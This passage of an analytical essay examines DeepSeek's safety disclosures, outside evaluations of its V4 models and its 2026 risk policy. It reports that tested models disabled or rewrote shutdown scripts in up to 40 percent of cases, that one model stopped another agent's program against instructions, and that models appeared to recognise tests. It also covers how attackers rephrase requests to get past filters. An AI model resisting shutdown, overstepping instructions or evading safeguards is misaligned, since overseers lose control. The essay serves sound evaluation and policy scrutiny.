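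This is a good objection to the figures measured with the filter. An attacker who noticed that certain words triggered a retraction could rephrase the request to avoid them, and a test that attaches 2,232 templates at random does not measure how often that works. The 4.3 percent unsafe rate therefore probably understates how often a determined attacker would succeed. The objection matters less for unfiltered R1, which already fails 85.9 percent of the time against random templates, so a determined attacker could not raise the rate much further.

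The same researcher complained that DeepSeek had not disclosed its training data. The supplement gives the number of mathematics problems and coding tasks DeepSeek used, but does not explain where they came from, how DeepSeek collected them, or whether they raise problems of bias or copyright. It also states that the base model learned from web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. These details are too vague for outsiders to check much. For example, they cannot tell whether questions from the public safety tests, which are all over the internet, were in the training data and raised the scores.

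DeepSeek does not seem to have replied to the commentary. During peer review, its researchers did answer a narrower question about data, though their answer has little bearing on safety. They told referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the base model had probably taken in some AI-generated text from the web. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found this rebuttal as convincing as one could expect in a publication.

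The last complaint was that the paper never discusses who is responsible if R1 produces harmful content. This is fair, and it is relevant to the question of staffing, since the report describes R1's behavior in detail but doesn't identify who at DeepSeek would have had the authority to delay its release.

### The dangers it did not test

The safety report measures whether a model gives unacceptable answers, but not frontier risks, the large-scale dangers that come with the most capable models, such as serious help with a biological weapon. A question about hacking can show that R1 will help, but an answer that counts as unsafe may be useless to a competent criminal or may provide the information needed to complete an attack. Finding out which requires a different kind of test, such as having the model try to break into a practice computer network or having experts judge whether its advice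 would get a novice past a difficult laboratory step.

None of the four sets of tests does this for cyberattacks, chemical weapons or biological weapons. None of them examines whether R1 could copy itself to other machines, resist being shut down, or deceive the people overseeing it. The in-house questions cover "mental manipulation" as a topic on which R1 might give bad advice, not as something R1 might do to users on a large scale.

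R1 may well have been too weak in early 2025 to pose most of these dangers, but only testing could establish that. Critics who say that DeepSeek publishes no safety work often mean that it publishes no tests of this kind, and in that narrower sense their complaint still holds after the *Nature* report.

### The account of unpublished tests

DeepSeek may have run some of the missing tests in private. The same week, Chow reported in the South China Morning Post article *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* that, according to one unnamed source, the company had evaluated its models for the ability to replicate themselves and carry out cyberattacks. Chow could not establish when DeepSeek had finished the tests or which models it had tested. DeepSeek published no results and did not respond to the newspaper.

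In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, published by the Taiwanese technology outlet DIGITIMES, Chang and Hsiao attributed the story to "unnamed sources", but they were relaying the South China Morning Post, so the claim still rests on one person. They plausibly suggested that the secrecy stems from Beijing's caution, which leads companies to keep information about AI risks confidential. Chow noted that Chinese companies generally had not announced such findings, while Anthropic and OpenAI regularly did.

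One anonymous source is weak evidence, and a person close to DeepSeek could have wanted to make it look responsible at a time when Beijing was promoting awareness of these risks. But the claim is modest, since a few engineers could run basic tests of this kind without a large department, and DeepSeek clearly had people able to design safety tests. The report is probably true, though it doesn't show how good the tests were.

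If this is true, DeepSeek was working on the dangers that Western critics worry about, and the claim that it did no safety work was wrong. But the complaint about disclosure becomes stronger, because DeepSeek would have had hacking test results to share and kept them from the people deciding whether to run, study or regulate its models. It had also signed a pledge that asked companies to share their research on frontier risks.

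### Other documents and later models

DeepSeek's website also has an undated document for users, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*. Most of it explains in simple terms how language models learn and produce text. It also says that DeepSeek builds special safety data for the later stage of training to align its models with human values. It lists internal risk management, safety assessments and red-teaming among the company's safety measures.

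DeepSeek says directly here that it tests its models for safety, but it gives no scores, dates or names to support this. The risks it discusses are fairly ordinary: false answers, privacy, copyright, data security, harmful content and bias. It discloses that it does red-teaming but not what the red team looks for.

The reports on DeepSeek's later models are a better test of whether the *Nature* report started a habit of publishing safety results. The first sign was discouraging, since Hashim found no safety evaluations in the V3.2 system card less than three months after the *Nature* report. One explanation is that R1 had referees and V3.2 did not, which would make the *Nature* report a one-off. Another is that DeepSeek kept running its in-house test but saw no reason to publish the scores, which would mean the *Nature* report described routine work that DeepSeek usually keeps private.

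The evaluation appendix of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports detailed comparisons of the model's web search and Chinese writing, including hundreds of writing tasks against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These comparisons don't measure safety. It also thanks outside or in-house testers for feedback on the models' capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's F for risk assessment in July 2026 is more relevant. If that grade was for V4, the reviewers had found little published testing for dangerous abilities. The grade would still be compatible with DeepSeek having published ordinary safety scores, as it did for R1.

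Testing a company's own models is also different from research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or interpretability (working out what happens inside them). The *Nature* supplement comes closest to alignment research in a short section on reward hacking, where a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. Alignment researchers study this problem, but any developer that uses reinforcement learning has to deal with it, if only to make its models good at coding. The safety report is so similar to a model card that it would probably not have raised the Future of Life Institute's count of DeepSeek's safety papers above zero.

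## Outside tests and the published risk policy of 2026

Three outside groups tested DeepSeek's V4 models in 2026, and DeepSeek paid for one of the tests. In December it published rules for deciding which models are too dangerous to release openly. The tests and the rules cover large-scale dangers that the *Nature* report left out.

### What the outside tests found

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), written for FAR.AI in May, reported that a publicly known weakness in V3.2's safeguards could still be exploited in V4-Pro. This is some evidence against DeepSeek having had a well-staffed safety team that spring, since tracking such weaknesses would be an obvious part of the team's job. But a team could have known about the weakness and failed to fix it.

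Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek released on 17 October. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), Fangcun ran 34 evaluations and found the model safer than earlier V4 models in several of them, including scenarios involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But when Fangcun warned the model that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. The rate fell to 2 percent when Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown.

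Fangcun's researchers thought the model was too intent on completing its task, writing that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". The drop to 2 percent fits this explanation, because a model that was trying to preserve itself would probably have disobeyed more often. But clear instructions didn't always work. In another test, the model stopped a second AI agent's program to free up memory, even though Fangcun had told it not to interfere.

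DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, free computing or special access. It did commission the third study, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in late November. V4 Pro 0813 rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 percent with them.

Fangcun and Concordia AI tested different models in different ways, so their results, 39 and 40 percent respectively, are not directly comparable. Fangcun used DeepSeek's public API (the connection through which other companies' software uses its models), so any filters DeepSeek applies there were presumably running. Both groups noticed that the models often seemed to recognise they were being tested. Concordia AI saw this frequently on its shutdown benchmark and urged care with the results. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the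 shutdown as part of a game, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

Concordia AI's study covered much more than the shutdown result. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) described an 84-page report with 36 evaluations. Sixteen measured what the model could do, 13 how it tended to behave, and seven how well its safeguards withstood attack. The evaluations covered hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control, and compared the model with its predecessor and with models from Z.ai, Moonshot AI and OpenAI.

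V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. It could help someone find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target on its own. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might help with tasks such as fixing a failed laboratory procedure. Its safety had improved substantially since the April version, but its safety scores still fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to it. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points.

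Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek had no right to review or veto the findings. The two agreed in advance on a payment that did not depend on the results. Those are good terms, although an evaluator that a developer chooses and pays still has some reason to please its client. The unflattering results suggest that Concordia AI was not lenient with DeepSeek.

DeepSeek launched V4 Pro on 13 August, 15 weeks before the report came out, so the report doesn't show that anyone tested the model for these dangers before release. It shows, though, that somebody at DeepSeek thought the dangers were worth paying an outsider to study and was willing to have bad results published.

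### The policy and its disappearance

On 3 December, about a week after Concordia AI's report, DeepSeek posted the 12-page "DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary" in the Transparency Center on its website. The Chinese news site 观察者网, working from copies saved by social media users, reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the file was gone the next day.

DeepSeek may have taken the file down to correct it, or because it disliked the speculation that it was about to give up open weights. Removing the summary doesn't cancel the policy, but it makes it harder to hold DeepSeek to it. Anyone who writes that DeepSeek "publishes" a risk policy should mention the removal.

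The policy covers four kinds of systemic risk, DeepSeek's term for what others call frontier risks:

- *Cyberattacks*, especially a model's ability to launch them on a large scale.
- *Chemical and biological risks*, meaning that a model makes it easier to design, develop, obtain, release or spread such weapons.
- *Harmful manipulation*, in which a model persuades or deceives large numbers of people, or sways powerful decision-makers.
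- *Loss of control*, in which a model's goals drift and people can no longer steer it, change it or shut it down.

This list is close to what Western critics mean by safety when they say that DeepSeek ignores it. It doesn't cover "core socialist values" or other political content, so it is hard to dismiss as censorship under the name of *anquan*.

For each area, DeepSeek says it will find out whether a model can do the dangerous thing, whether it tends to, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. As Liu explained, a model that can deceive people but isn't inclined to is different from one that does. The shutdown tests mostly concern inclination, since a model that can program can easily rewrite a script.

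### Separate approval for the service and the weights

The policy requires separate approval for DeepSeek's online service and for its open weights, because only the service has the filter. DeepSeek could therefore approve a model for the service but not for open release.

Before DeepSeek releases any weights, it must test the model in all four areas without the service's guardrails. This is probably the most useful rule in the policy, because a company that tested only its filtered service would have seen something like the 12 percent Concordia AI found for V4 Pro and missed the 40 percent found without guardrails.

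DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with other companies' models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) noted that DeepSeek does this separately for each risk area, not by overall ranking.

| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
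| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against red lines, strict safeguards, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | No release unless the analysis shows a sufficient safety margin below the red lines; the committee must also approve |

A red line marks a danger that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. DeepSeek has five kinds of red line, and each depends on where the model runs, who poses the threat and what the model would enable them to do. The company bases its red lines on the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI therefore helped write the standard that DeepSeek applies to its models and also tested one of them for a fee, which is a close relationship for an independent evaluator.

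Comparing a model with what is already available makes some sense. If people can download a better hacking model from another company, a slightly worse one from DeepSeek adds little to what attackers can already do. But the comparison also means that a model's tier can fall without any change to the model. If DeepSeek has an L2 model and a rival releases the weights of a stronger one, DeepSeek's model becomes L1, and DeepSeek no longer has to analyse it against the red lines or ask the committee to approve it. If every developer followed this rule, a release by the least cautious one could loosen the requirements for all the others.

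The policy partly addresses this by requiring DeepSeek to record how much a release would add to an existing danger and its cumulative contribution, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). Recording the cumulative danger is useful only if someone can block a release because of it, but the committee doesn't have to vote on an L1 model.

The tiers don't account for weak safeguards, as the case of V4 Pro 0813 shows. Concordia AI placed the model's dangerous abilities below the open-weight state of the art in every area, so it would probably have been L1 throughout. DeepSeek could then have released it after an ordinary assessment, even though its safeguards performed badly under attack. That assessment might catch weak safeguards. Concordia AI warned that lower dangerous abilities don't necessarily mean a lower risk once a model is in use.

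### An invented model under the rules

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that is worse than the best open-weight model at chemistry and biology, at manipulation, and at escaping control, but as good as the best closed models at hacking. It would be rated L1 in the first three areas and L3 in cyberattacks. The ratings aren't averaged, so the L3 alone would block the release of the weights unless DeepSeek could show a safety margin.

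DeepSeek would first test the model in all four areas without its filter, then compare the hacking results with the red lines. If one red line were a model that lets an amateur shut down a hospital's computers, the evaluators would have to judge how far an amateur could get with a private copy. They couldn't count on the filter or on closing the amateur's account.

If the evaluators concluded that the amateur would still fail at several stages, DeepSeek could record the safety margin and ask the ethics committee to approve the release. If the amateur would come close to succeeding, DeepSeek would have to withhold the weights. It could delay the release, switch to another version, or try to remove the model's hacking ability and test it again.

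DeepSeek might still offer the original model online. The service needs its own approval, where the filter and DeepSeek's ability to cut off a user do count. If the remaining risk was still unacceptable, DeepSeek would not release the service either under the policy. This goes further than the December 2024 pledge, which did not require companies to hold back a dangerous model.

### The ethics committee and the safety team

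An AI Technology Ethics Committee oversees the policy and must approve any release of L2 or L3 weights. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs. Members come from management and from the *anquan*, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts when necessary.

If the committee had one member from each of those groups, it would have exactly seven people, one of them from the *anquan* team. The others would include people who build DeepSeek's models and people who run its products. A committee needs members who understand what it is approving, so this isn't necessarily bad. But what is known about the membership doesn't guarantee that someone worried about a release could stop it.

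The policy also separates the people who evaluate models from the people who manage releases. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) described this as strict organisational independence. The rule is sensible because someone with a launch deadline is badly placed to judge whether a test result is serious. Commercial pressure could still influence the committee's vote.

Evaluators who are independent of the release managers sound much more like a safety team than a committee does, since committee members can have other jobs and meet a few times a year. If DeepSeek follows its own rule requiring this separation, it has such evaluators or will soon need them.

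The *anquan* team may not need many people, since a few engineers could do the routine tests and leave the harder ones to a contractor such as Concordia AI. DeepSeek has not disclosed the team's size, leader, budget or start date. Yicai Global called the committee "newly established", but the team may be much older. The policy is therefore good evidence about DeepSeek's arrangements in December 2026 but very weak evidence about January 2025, when the criticism began.

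### DeepSeek's case for open weights

In the policy, DeepSeek restated its commitment to open weights and argued that openness is not itself a risk. It said open weights speed up research and innovation, let outsiders check a model's behaviour, and let users keep their data on their own machines. It also argued that they make society less dependent on any single provider and let people defending computer networks adapt a model to their needs.

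Some of these benefits are real but don't require releasing the most dangerous models. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own computers can use an L1 model. The argument about defence is stronger for hacking, where the same ability can help someone find a flaw and repair it, than for biological weapons, where a defence may take years to develop.

The argument about transparency is also weaker than it looks for V4, because Concordia AI and Fangcun both tested DeepSeek's models through an API, as they could have done with a closed model. Open weights do allow other research, such as studying a model's internal workings, and they let outsiders repeat a test on exactly the same model years later.

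DeepSeek says that its licences and terms of use will cover the harms listed in the policy. This is hard to reconcile with releasing weights mainly under the MIT licence, which lets people use a model for almost anything. Stricter terms would also do little to stop a criminal. DeepSeek also promises to follow public reports and research about its models after release. This could help it catch old weaknesses, such as the one FAR.AI found, before they reach a new model, but it would not fix copies that people had already downloaded.

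### What the policy leaves to DeepSeek

The policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, as ChinaTechNews pointed out. Some judgement is unavoidable, because there is no agreed number for how much help with a biological weapon is too much. But two careful teams could disagree about whether the same results show a sufficient safety margin, and outsiders would have trouble telling which was right. DeepSeek records the margin internally and has not committed to publishing the full analysis.

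The published reactions so far come mostly from journalists. Liu doubted whether AI companies would keep rules they wrote for themselves once safety conflicted with profit. 程 called the policy only a starting point and thought the real difficulties were how to measure a safety margin, whether companies would keep testing without guardrails, and whether they could react in time to signs of danger after release. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have also recently disclosed safety measures, so DeepSeek may have been responding to pressure on the whole industry.

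DeepSeek has not yet judged a release under the policy. Concordia AI's report covers an outside test of one model and came out before the policy, so it can't show whether DeepSeek follows the policy.

The next release should provide some evidence of whether DeepSeek follows its policy. The company has promised to publish a model card with every general-purpose model, confirming that it completed the assessment, listing the risk areas covered, summarizing the results and giving its reasons for releasing the model. If the next card doesn't mention safety, as V3.2's didn't, outsiders will know without seeing internal records that DeepSeek has broken its policy.
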